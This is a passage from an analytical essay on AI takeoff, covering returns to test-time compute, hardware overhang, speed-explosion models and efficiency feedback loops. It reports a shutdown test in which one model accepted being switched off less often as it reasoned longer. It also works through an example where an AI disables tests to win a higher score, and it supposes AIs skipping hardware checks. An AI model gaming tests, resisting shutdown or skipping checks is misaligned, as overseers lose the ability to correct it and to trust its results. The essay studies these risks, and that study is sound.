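A group never has to do worse than one instance, because the owner can always ignore every answer but one. To know when to do that, she has to compare the two, and matching outputs won't help, because the group is supposed to answer differently. She needs checks of a kind that a faster chip doesn't call for:

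- Compare the group with a single instance that has the same total computing budget, on tasks with known answers. Do this separately for each kind of task, since the same team can do very well at financial analysis and very badly at crafting.
- Repeat the comparison whenever the group grows substantially. Results from four agents are a poor guide to four hundred.
- Run pairs of copies on the same tasks and count how often both fail, to find out how much a vote among them is worth.
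- Have something other than another copy judge the results, such as a test program, a different model or a person. A different model may still share some of the same errors.
- Before a result goes into the group's shared records, rerun the experiment behind it.

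## What an AI gains by spending more compute on each problem

The owner of the bug-fixing AI can spend ten times as much compute on one bug report by assigning ten copies to it or by letting one copy work for ten hours instead of one. The weights stay the same with either method, and the extra compute is wasted if it doesn't lead to a different answer.

For ordinary reports, putting ten copies on the same report is a poor use of ten times the compute. Ten copies working on separate reports repair six faults an hour, while ten copies on one report repair at most one. Extra compute per problem makes sense when no other reports are waiting, when one fault matters far more than the rest, or when an hour of work almost never succeeds, as with many research problems.

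### Answers that improve with time

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, considered a robot that has to classify each object on a conveyor belt before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to get the object right, but a correct answer that comes too late is worthless. They proposed giving such robots what they called anytime algorithms, which always have some answer ready, so the robot can stop them at any moment, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way with computing time.

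A performance profile is the curve of answer quality against computing time. Dean and Boddy describe several shapes:

- **One-shot improvement.** The answer is worthless until the algorithm finishes, and more time adds nothing after that.
- **Linear improvement.** Each second adds the same amount, either forever or up to a ceiling.
- **Diminishing returns.** Quality keeps rising, but each second adds no more than the one before.

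If returns diminish and the robot has several objects to classify, it does best to spend each moment on the object where that moment adds the most. By the same rule, the owner should stop working on a report once the next hour would add more elsewhere. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder case of a system that combines several anytime algorithms. The bug-fixing AI faces this problem if it must divide its time between writing repairs and testing them.

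Dean and Boddy assume that more time never makes an answer worse. This is provably true if the algorithm can measure the quality of its answers exactly and keeps the best one so far. For example, a program that looks for short routes between cities can add up the length of each route and replace the old one only if the new one is shorter. If q(s) is the quality of the answer it finds at time s, then at time t it returns an answer of quality

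Q(t) = max q(s) over all s ≤ t,

which can't fall as t grows. A language model that reasons for longer has no such guarantee. It usually gives its latest conclusion, and it can't measure whether that is better than the conclusion it had an hour earlier.

### Three ways to spend compute on one problem

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "test-time scaling" for methods that improve a model's results with extra computation while its weights stay frozen. A model can spend that computation in three main ways.

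- **Deeper search.** The system looks further ahead through possible sequences of moves, as a chess program does.
- **More samples.** The system makes many attempts at the same problem and has some way to choose among them, such as a vote or a test program.
- **Longer reasoning.** The model writes more text before it answers, so it can check its work and try another approach.

All three mostly help a model find a correct line of reasoning and add little to what it knows, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) points out. They can still partly make up for a weaker model. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, smaller models sometimes beat much larger ones when both get the same amount of inference compute.

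### Chess ratings and computing power

Chess has the longest record of returns to search. The computer scientist Edward Felten, writing for Princeton CITP in January 2018, presented a graph of chess programs' Elo ratings since the 1980s. A player rated 100 Elo points above another should score about 64% against them. The programs' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, although computers and chess algorithms both improved exponentially. Felten suspects that designing better machines works the same way, in which case machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly, but he says nobody can know this for sure.

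The line is straight partly because Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in rating therefore means exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent, so whether the returns look linear depends on the measure. Felten's analogy would be stronger if there were a natural unit for skill at designing machines.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with their computing power, which rose by a factor of about 10^8 over that period. Ten times as much computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 points per doubling. A program that gains 73 points should score about 60% against its former self. Ten times the compute makes a program about four times as likely to win as to lose against an opponent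 that was previously its equal, so returns also diminish when measured in odds.

They also found that computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings. That figure isn't the share of progress due to better hardware, because newer programs also had better algorithms, and a regression on compute alone attributes to compute any algorithmic progress that came with it. Separating the two effects requires holding either compute or algorithms fixed.

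The engineers of IBM's Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, estimated that a machine ten times as fast would gain about 200 rating points, or 60 per doubling of speed. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program could have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, whereas Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second to reach it. Faster hardware thus gives a fixed program steady but expensive gains, while a better algorithm can replace an enormous amount of hardware.

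The results for other fields are similar. Ten times the compute was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points in Go, three-day weather forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate, and 6.7 more points out of 100 in predicting protein shapes.

### One model at three effort settings

AI companies let customers choose how much reasoning a model does, so evaluators can directly measure what more reasoning gains. The table uses results for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The results are for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of puzzles in which the model has to work out a rule from a few examples. The price per token is the same at every setting, so cost is a reasonable proxy for compute.

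| Effort | Cost per task | Score | Gain per doubling of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1.68 | 62.22% | |
| Medium | $2.39 | 71.67% | 18.6 points |
| High | $2.74 | 72.08% | 2.1 points |

The last column is an extrapolation, because neither step comes close to doubling the cost. The 0.41-point gain from medium to high could also be luck, since it is about half a task in a set of 120. Still, the return per doubling fell by almost 90% from the first step to the second. At the max setting, the model got no score because its requests timed out, and like Dean and Boddy's robot, it gained nothing from answers that would have come too late.

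The next model showed a similar flattening. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), going from high to max effort raised Opus 5's score from 88.3% to 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and left it at 97.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize describes this levelling off as typical of models it tests at several settings. At high effort, Opus 5 scored 16 points more than Opus 4.8, a larger gain than the 10 points Opus 4.8 had gained by going from low to high effort. This comparison is rough because Opus 5 may have used a different amount of compute.

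Researchers find the same pattern when they control the length of reasoning themselves. In *s1* (2025), a model scored 57% on a mathematics competition with about 7,300 tokens of reasoning per problem. Every method tested in the paper eventually stopped improving or hit a limit such as the size of the context window.

Repeated sampling also has diminishing returns. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites work by Brown and colleagues in which performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. Success on a single problem should rise much faster. If each attempt has a 10% chance, 50 attempts almost always include a success. But problems vary in difficulty. Suppose the chance of success per attempt is 1 in 10 for a quarter of the problems, 1 in 100 for another quarter, 1 in 1,000 for another and 1 in 10,000 for the rest. Each tenfold increase in attempts then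 lets the AI solve roughly another quarter of the problems.

How much an AI gains from extra compute depends on its harness as well as the model. OpenAI reported that the harness settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 also cut its output tokens to a sixth. Someone who tests an AI with a poor harness may therefore conclude that it needs far more compute than it does.

### Search that makes a program play worse

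Step 3 of the argument is that these gains can't make the AI worse. Diminishing returns are consistent with that, but around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau described artificial games that contradict it. In these games, a program that searches deeper chooses worse moves.

A simplified game shows how this can happen. Every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. Suppose wins are scattered at random and make up 61.8% of positions at every level of the game. The program judges positions by a rule of thumb that is wrong 10% of the time, and its errors are independent.

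If the AI judges a position directly, it is wrong 10% of the time. If it looks ahead and works backward from its judgements of later positions, its error rate changes.

| Moves ahead | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% |

The program gets worse as it searches deeper because it always picks the option that looks best, and an option can look best by mistake. A lost position looks won if the program misjudges either of the two replies. If it misjudges each reply 10% of the time, it makes this mistake 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). Each further level gives errors another chance to spread upward. Only a search that reaches the end of the game, where the program no longer has to guess, removes these errors.

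Real chess seems to avoid this problem. Neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, and judgements often become more reliable as the game gets closer to a decision. In Thompson and colleagues' data, programs with more compute also play better. So Nau's result doesn't mean that deeper search will usually fail. It does disprove the general claim, because only the amount of search changes while the program and its rule of thumb stay the same.

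### Choosing among samples

Taking the best of many samples can fail for the same reason. Suppose the bug-fixing AI repairs a hard fault in 5% of attempts. A hundred attempts will almost certainly include a repair that works, and a perfect checker would find it. Without a checker, the owner has to pick one at random, and her chance of getting a working repair is still 5%.

Most checkers fall between these extremes. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct repairs and a fraction f of wrong ones. The AI submits a random repair from those that pass, or from all of them if none pass. The table gives the chance that the submitted repair is correct.

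| Attempts | No checker | f = 10% | f = 1% | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 25% | 36% | 40% |
| 100 | 5% | 32% | 82% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 32% | 83% | 100% |

With many attempts, the chance approaches a ceiling of

0.9p / (0.9p + f(1 − p)),

where p is the success rate of one attempt. For p = 0.05 and f = 0.1, the ceiling is 32%. Once there, the owner gains nothing from more compute, but a great deal from a better checker. The harder the problem, the lower the ceiling, because wrong repairs outnumber correct ones by more.

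Choosing among more attempts can also lower the success rate, because a larger search is more likely to find a flaw in the scoring. Suppose the AI repairs an easier fault in 60% of attempts, but one attempt in 1,000 disables the tests in a way that earns a higher score than any honest repair. If the AI always submits the highest-scoring attempt, its success rate is about 99% with ten attempts, 90% with a hundred and 37% with a thousand. Beyond about 510 attempts, it does worse than it would with a single attempt.

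A vote among samples needs no separate checker, but like a vote among copies, it fails when most samples share a mistake. Guo and colleagues' experiment showed a similar weakness in tests that the model writes for itself.

### Longer reasoning, lower accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against step 3 for today's language models. It introduces tasks on which models do worse as they reason for longer. In the simplest, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematics or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always two.

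Researchers lengthened the model's reasoning in two ways. In one set-up, they told the model how much to think and repeated each budget three times. In the other, they let the model decide how much to think, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five pieces of distracting mathematics, the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

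That is the most dramatic figure in the paper, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that gets confused early may write more as a result, so the length could be a symptom of the error rather than its cause. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, R1 showed no such fall, but Claude Opus 4 did. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little or no reasoning to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractions, and to about 80% with code distractions. Because the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning, the extra reasoning probably caused this loss.

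The models' reasoning shows that they went wrong by trying to use everything in the prompt. They sometimes reached the simple answer and then went back to the distractions. They also mistook simple questions for famous puzzles. One question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were, and some models began working on the birthday paradox.

On a more realistic task, models had to predict 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

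These effects vary between models and tasks. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning when the distracting material was code. On logic puzzles, Opus 4 first got better, then worse, then better again as its reasoning budget grew. Gema and colleagues designed their own tasks to provoke failures, and they found no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. So the experiments don't show that longer reasoning usually lowers accuracy.

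The models date from 2025, but newer ones are not immune, as GPT-6 Astra's drop in score at low effort suggests.

"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" includes a test of goal risk that asked models whether they would accept being switched off. As the reasoning got longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated wish to continue was real, and most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend. Still, an owner who tested Sonnet 4 only with short reasoning would have got a different picture of what it says it wants.

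### Whether long runs fail less predictably

A later experiment by some of the same researchers is a weak further counterexample. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into bias and variance. A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and much of it is variance if the answer is different each time. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

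Researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question from several models, on science questions, programming tasks and other tests. The longer a model reasoned, the more incoherent its errors were, meaning that they varied more from one answer to the next. This held even within a single question, when the researchers compared the longer half of a model's answers with the shorter half, though the two halves were about equally accurate. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, the models did better on science questions, and the errors of every model except Sonnet 4 became slightly less incoherent.

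That is partly good news for the owner, because she can reduce variance by combining several answers. Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 answers from one model to each science question. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. This method works for questions and for repairs that the AI tests on a spare copy of the customer's software. Hägele and colleagues note that it is impractical when an AI acts in the world, because the AI usually can't undo its actions and start again.

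Critics on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected mainly to the word "incoherence". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the paper's technical definition is uninteresting and that the paper switches between it and the ordinary meaning. The criticism seems fair, because a model that makes one random slip in a thousand answers would score close to 1, the most incoherent value, though most people would call it very reliable. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* claims that something unrelated to the models could also explain the results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but calls for separate measures for failures with different causes and remedies.

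These objections mostly concern the paper's larger conclusion, that advanced AIs are more likely to fail erratically than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. For competence risk, the accuracy figures matter more, and they give little reason to expect more compute to make an AI worse at tasks like these.

### Measuring the curve before relying on it

Of the three gains, extra compute per problem carries the most risk to an AI's competence, because it is useful only when it changes the answer. The owner therefore has to check whether the new answers are better.

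A simple test catches most cases where extra compute lowers performance. The owner runs the AI at several compute budgets on tasks that have known answers and were not used to tune the system, then plots the score against the compute. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends such curves for spotting diminishing returns and saturation, but they show declines equally well. If the score peaks at four hours per report, the owner sets the limit at four hours. The weights are unchanged, so returning to a smaller budget restores the old performance.

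Researchers should look at the whole curve of score against budget. They sometimes report only the average slope between all pairs of budgets, which can hide a fall. If an AI scores 50%, 70% and 60% with one, two and three hours, the three slopes are 20, 5 and −10 points an hour. Their average is 5, which suggests that more time helps, although the score fell by 10 points in the third hour.

The test has to be large enough to separate a real decline from chance. Near a 60% success rate, a fall of 10 points is twice the standard error with about 190 tasks at each budget, and a fall of 5 points needs about 770. Running 190 reports for one, two, four and eight hours each takes 2,850 hours of the AI's time, or a little over a day for a hundred copies working in parallel. The eight-hour runs take more than half of that time.

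The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. Standard arithmetic tests would have missed the failures Gema and colleagues found, so the sample should include the long, cluttered reports that customers send, with a separate curve for each kind. The grades must also come from something other than the checker the AI uses to choose among its attempts. Otherwise a repair that fools the checker will also raise the curve. The owner can repeat her safety tests at every budget to watch for changes in the AI's goals.

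The curve covers only the budgets that someone has tried, and extending such a curve is unreliable, as Opus 4's rise, fall and recovery on logic puzzles shows. If nobody has tested an AI for more than eight hours, a thousand hours on a research problem is outside its measured range. The problem may also have no known answer, and then the AI's owner can judge the result only with a checker she trusts, such as a proof or an experiment.

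## Takeoff driven by hardware alone

Conclusion B, that competence risk would not slow a takeoff driven by speed, copies and compute, matters only if hardware can drive a takeoff. Some hardware gains happen only once. If the owner of the bug-fixing AI finds a warehouse of unused chips, she can run more copies the next day, but her output stops growing when every chip is busy. Other gains could repeat, because copies that design a faster chip could then run faster on it as they design the next one.

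### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing computers that could run many more or faster AIs as soon as the software exists. Bostrom uses the term in *Superintelligence*, and *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom 2014) explains how an overhang could arise. If computing power keeps doubling before anyone finds the algorithms for general intelligence, the computers to run them will be cheap and plentiful by the time someone does, and the AIs could spread across them until they outnumber people. For example, if computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the algorithms come 20 years after the hardware is ready, the money that would have paid for one AI at the start will pay for about a thousand.

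*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the common argument that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI within a few decades. Sandberg (2010) summarises its conclusions in *Why early singularities are softer*. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing as its makers can afford. They will have little left to run extra copies, and the takeoff can go only as fast as the world builds computers. If software is the obstacle, there will be far more hardware than one AI needs when the software is ready, and the takeoff could be sudden. So the sooner the software is ready, the more gradual the takeoff should be.

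Sandberg thinks software progress may be slow because discoveries have to come one after another, so that 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 do in ten. This reasoning also weakens the case for a sharp takeoff, because if extra human researchers add so little, extra AI researchers may not add much either, at least when they work in parallel. An overhang would help more if the AI could use it to think faster, but today it can do that only to a limited extent, since the largest speed-up on sale in 2026 is 14-fold.

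A different problem for the gradual takeoff case is that training a modern AI takes far more computing than running it. For each token of training text, the model makes a prediction and then works backward to adjust its weights, which together take about three times as much computing as the prediction alone. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. In another 100 days, the same chips could generate up to 90 trillion tokens, or about 10 million a second. That is enough for 260,000 copies that each write 40 tokens a second. Real servers would run fewer copies, because generating text one token at a time uses chips less efficiently. Still, even if training had used all the developer's chips, they could run a large workforce on the day training ended.

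### How many copies could run in 2026

Prices give a rough idea of how many chips a copy needs. At its measured speed of 40 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.6 writes 144,000 tokens an hour, for which Anthropic charges $3.60 at the standard rate. Renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, costs very roughly $2.50 an hour. Unless Anthropic sells at a loss, a copy that mostly writes uses at most one or two such chips. It probably uses less, because the price also has to cover other costs and profit, so one copy per chip is a cautious round figure.

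The number of chips is harder to estimate. Suppose that a leading AI company controls the equivalent of 2 million H100s and that the whole world has 30 million. Both are guesses for 2026 and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Suppose the company uses 1% of its chips, equivalent to 20,000 H100s, to run AI researchers. The table shows how much its research output would grow if it used all its chips for this, or all the world's, based on the parallel exponent λ from the section on copies.

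| Chips that run AI researchers | Copies | Output if λ = 0.4 | Output if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the company's | 20,000 | 1 | 1 |
| All the company's | 2 million | 6 | 32 |
| All the world's | 30 million | 19 | 241 |

The multiples depend on how much of the hardware was doing something else before, not on how many copies fit on a chip. If each chip ran ten copies, the numbers in the second column would be ten times as large and the last two columns would stay the same. At $2.50 an hour per chip, the company's chips would cost about $44 billion a year to rent and the world's about $660 billion, so few developers could pay for either for long without income from customers. The table also leaves out the chips the researchers would need for their experiments.

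Much of the overhang may also be gone before an AI is good enough to use it. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speed, one reader asks why a project would wait until its AI reached human level to buy hardware that was cheap and helpful. Another replies that an AI may be unable to use the extra resources until it crosses some threshold, at which point they suddenly become valuable. Developers' behaviour supports the first reader's point. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Customers also pay several times the normal price for faster answers, which they would be unlikely to do if suitable chips were idle.

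A one-off gain in research speed could still be dangerous. If a company's research suddenly went 32 times as fast, it could do a decade's work in about four months, provided that nothing else held it up. But its research would not keep getting faster unless it got more or better chips.

### The speed explosion

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the name "speed explosion" for a loop in which computers run the designers of the next computers. He takes his schedule from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work. Once AIs do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years of work in one year, and the two years after that in six months. The total is

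2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

However many doublings there are, they all fit into four years. The tenth would come about a day and a half before the end.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky distinguishes engineers who use computers to design chips from engineers who themselves run on the chips. He guesses that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, the next doubling might take 19 months instead of 18. (One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old machines, and Yudkowsky replied that a cluster of them would do.) But if the engineers ran on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would make them 64 times as fast.

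Yudkowsky's version has no separate generations, because every improvement reaches the designers at once. If y is the time the designers have experienced, speed doubles every two years of y, and the designers experience time at the rate

dy/dt = 2^(y/2),

which gives infinite speed after 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years. The schedule with separate generations takes 4 years because each set of designers has to finish a new chip before anyone can run on it.

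His loop also allows for stalls in research. If the designers are running at 64 times normal speed and make no progress for ten years of their own time, about eight weeks pass for people outside. But this works only if everything the designers need speeds up with them, including robots, sensors, factories, investors and customers.

Solomonoff's original version, which Chalmers credits as the source of the argument, worked through numbers more than speed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years when human computer scientists did the work. A fixed yearly budget would buy more and more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still. If c is the size of the scientific community, with people and machines counted together, and x is the computing a dollar buys, his equations are

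dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where R is the rate of spending and A, about 0.17 a year, sets the four-year halving. With R = 1, the first year's budget would buy machines equal to the whole human community, and c becomes infinite in under five years. With R = 0.1 it takes about 11 years, and with R = 0.01 about 21. Since spending a hundredth as much delays the end only about fivefold, most of the growth in his model comes from the feedback.

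Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down before that point. He still thought that his artificial community could become 100 times as productive as the human one within the 11 years, and compared the effect to a century of inventions arriving in a single year. He added in an afterthought that a machine n times as large should be more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas much better than people can. That would put λ above 1. The experiments with teams of copies offer little support for this claim.

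The economist Robin Hanson (1996) told Yudkowsky on a mailing list that computer power is not the same as smartness, and asked for a more detailed argument that computer power would keep doubling with every subjective year or two of work. Yudkowsky (1998) later wrote that his schedule of doublings was an illustration of positive feedback and not a plausible scenario, since nothing justified an endless series of equal doublings. He kept the weaker claim that once technology can speed up the researchers, we can no longer use the history of human progress to predict how fast progress will go.

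### When each doubling takes more work

Suppose that each doubling takes k times as much work as the last. The designers are twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes k/2 times as long as the one before, and the total is

2 + 2(k/2) + 2(k/2)² + … = 4/(2 − k) years,

if k is less than 2.

| k | Total time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years |
| 1.14 | 4.7 years |
| 1.5 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 40 years |
| 2 or more | No finite date |

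At k = 2, the extra speed just offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes two years. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The best evidence on k comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that keeping this up took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Transistor counts doubled 21 or 22 times in between, so the number of researchers needed grew by about 14% per doubling. That makes k about 1.14, far below 2. On this evidence, the rising difficulty of research would delay the end of the schedule by less than a year.

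*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a 2022 working paper, argues that the case for a rapid explosion in AI rests on implausible assumptions about growth. It may be right, but the rising difficulty of chip research is not enough to establish this for hardware. A bigger problem for hardware-driven takeoff is the assumption that better chips make the AI designers faster. As one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out, Moore's law concerns the number of transistors. Since the mid-2000s, extra transistors have mostly let chips do more things at once, so they would tend to let more AI designers run in parallel instead of making each one think faster.

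If each doubling of chip performance doubles the number of copies but leaves their speed unchanged, it multiplies useful work by 2^λ, by the definition of λ. The same correction applies to the figures from Bloom and colleagues, which also count people working in parallel. If λ is 0.4, 18 times as many researchers did only about 3.2 times as much useful work. The table gives the total time for the infinite series of doublings, with both corrections.

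| What a better chip provides | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster copies | 4.2 years | 4.5 years | 4.7 years |
| More copies | 10 years | 5.8 years | 4.7 years |

Even with a low λ, the series ends within ten years, so diminishing returns to research don't by themselves rule out a hardware takeoff. But every figure in the table assumes that chips can be made instantly once they are designed.

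### Ord's condition for an endless acceleration

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what happens when each trip around the loop takes some time. He calls that time the generation time, by analogy with the spread of a disease, where it is the time between one infection and the next. Let T_n be the length of the nth pass and ΔA_n the capability it adds. Ord proves that capability grows without limit by some finite date if, and only if,

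T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite, and ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite.

If the total time is infinite, only a finite number of passes fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite too, however large the gains. Ord gives the example of a loop whose nth pass takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability grows far faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually exceeds any number. If the passes shorten slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and capability grows without limit within that time even if the nth pass adds only 1/n.

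The speed explosion more than meets Ord's condition. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double with each generation. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first pass takes two years, all the passes together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

If the generation time has a minimum, however short, only a finite number of generations can fit before any given date, so growth cannot become infinite by then. Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. He expects growth to speed up at first, as AI labour shortens each generation. Once generations reach their minimum length, he expects growth to settle into a steady exponential, faster than the one human researchers achieved, and later to level off as the technology approaches its limits.

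He does not find this very reassuring, because even if AI made research ten times as fast and there were no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Designing chips and building factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops through which AIs could increase the supply of AI labour: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and building more chips. The software loop has the shortest delay because it needs no new hardware, and the next section covers it. Better chips have to be manufactured, and a large increase in the number of chips requires new factories, along with the machines and power stations that serve them.

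Ord puts generation times at seconds for a change to an AI's harness, months for a better way to train a model, and decades for a successor to EUV lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. The next table adds rough current lead times for three hardware projects. Its split of each lead time into thinking and waiting is a guess that favours the AI, because it counts nearly all design work as thinking.

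| Project | Thinking | Waiting | Total now | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip for an existing factory | 24 months | 6 months | 30 months | 8.4 months | 6.2 months |
| New manufacturing process | 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 26.4 months | 24.2 months |
| New factory | 6 months | 30 months | 36 months | 30.6 months | 30.1 months |

Amdahl's law applies here too. Processing a wafer (the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its chips) takes hundreds of steps over about three months, and many of those steps take as long as the chemistry requires. The chips must then be packaged, tested and installed. A manufacturer can finish a wafer sooner by giving it priority over others, and robots could put up a building faster than people do. AIs will surely find other ways to save time, but there will be less time left to save after each one.

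Release dates can make the feedback loop look shorter than it is. A company with several design teams can release a new chip every year even if each chip takes two and a half years, but the designers of next year's chip can't have used this year's, so the loop still takes two and a half years. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. For chips, such a report would need to give the full time from one design to the next.

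Suppose each hardware improvement cycle doubles performance. The first cycle takes two years, and the AIs shorten every later one to one year.

| Years from the start | No minimum | Minimum of one year | Two years every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unlimited | 8 times | 4 times |
| 10 | – | 512 times | 32 times |
| 20 | – | 524,288 times | 1,024 times |

With a one-year minimum, performance doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. This is much faster than doubling every two years and would transform the world within a couple of decades, but people would have years to see what is happening.

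Each pass might bring more than one doubling. AIs that think 64 times as fast as people would have 64 years to think during each one-year pass, and they might come up with something much better than the usual next chip. This argument would be strong in mathematics, but it is weaker in chip manufacturing, where designers learn a great deal from how the last generation turned out. After a few years of thought, they may have little left to learn until new wafers arrive. If the gains per pass did keep growing, growth would be faster than exponential, but by Ord's theorem it would still not become infinite.

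More chips of the same design would help less. A new factory provides more copies but no faster ones, so each doubling of production raises research output by only 32% if λ is 0.4, and by 68% if λ is 0.75. A production loop would also need AIs that can do physical work, or many people willing to do it.

Physics gives a rough estimate of how far hardware can improve. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers, while erasing a single bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Assuming an operation has to erase about a thousand bits, chips could become about 250,000 times as efficient, or 18 doublings. With one doubling a year, they would reach this limit in under 20 years. A computer that avoided erasing bits could in principle do better. Chip production has a limit of similar size. If AI chips draw about 50 gigawatts today, using all the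 sunlight that reaches the Earth would allow about 22 doublings, though people would need some of that sunlight for other purposes long before then.

Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but sees no reason to think that human brains are close to them. His argument therefore requires only a long run of doublings, which is probably physically possible. The time this would take depends mainly on the factories.

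### Checking each new generation of chips

The AIs in a hardware loop keep their weights, so moving them to each new generation of chips requires the same checks as any other port. Most of these checks take less time on faster chips, but a fault that appears only after weeks of heavy use still takes weeks to find. Suppose every new chip has to run ordinary work for a month before the AIs move onto it. In the schedule without delays, the passes take 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, so from the sixth pass on, the check takes longer than the design. A fixed check of any length makes the total time over endless passes infinite, which by Ord's theorem is enough to prevent a literal speed explosion. The AIs could avoid the delay by skipping the check, at the risk of running on faulty chips.

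They have little reason to do so as long as the factories take a year. A month of checks then lengthens each pass from 12 months to 13, which lowers growth from 2 times a year to about 1.9 times. So conclusion B holds for a hardware-driven takeoff, in that competence risk would hardly slow it. But such a takeoff would be gradual anyway, because the chips have to be made.

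## Takeoff driven by more AI researchers of the same ability

A hardware takeoff has to wait for factories, but a developer could avoid that wait if its AI researchers found ways to run AI with less computing. Suppose its chips run 1,000 copies of an AI researcher, and the copies find a way to halve the computing each needs. The same chips can then run 2,000 equally able copies, which should find the next saving sooner.

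Alan Chan and colleagues estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AIs reach expert level in AI research at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could do the work of millions of top human researchers or more. At the current rate of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

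### When the loop speeds up

Let A be efficiency, the number of AI researchers that one unit of computing can run. The growth equation from the section on copies then reads

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β),

where R is research labour, λ is the parallel exponent, δ is a constant, and β measures how quickly new savings get harder to find. If AIs do all the research on a fixed amount of computing K, then R = K × A, and efficiency grows at the rate

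(dA/dt)/A = δ K^λ A^(λ−β).

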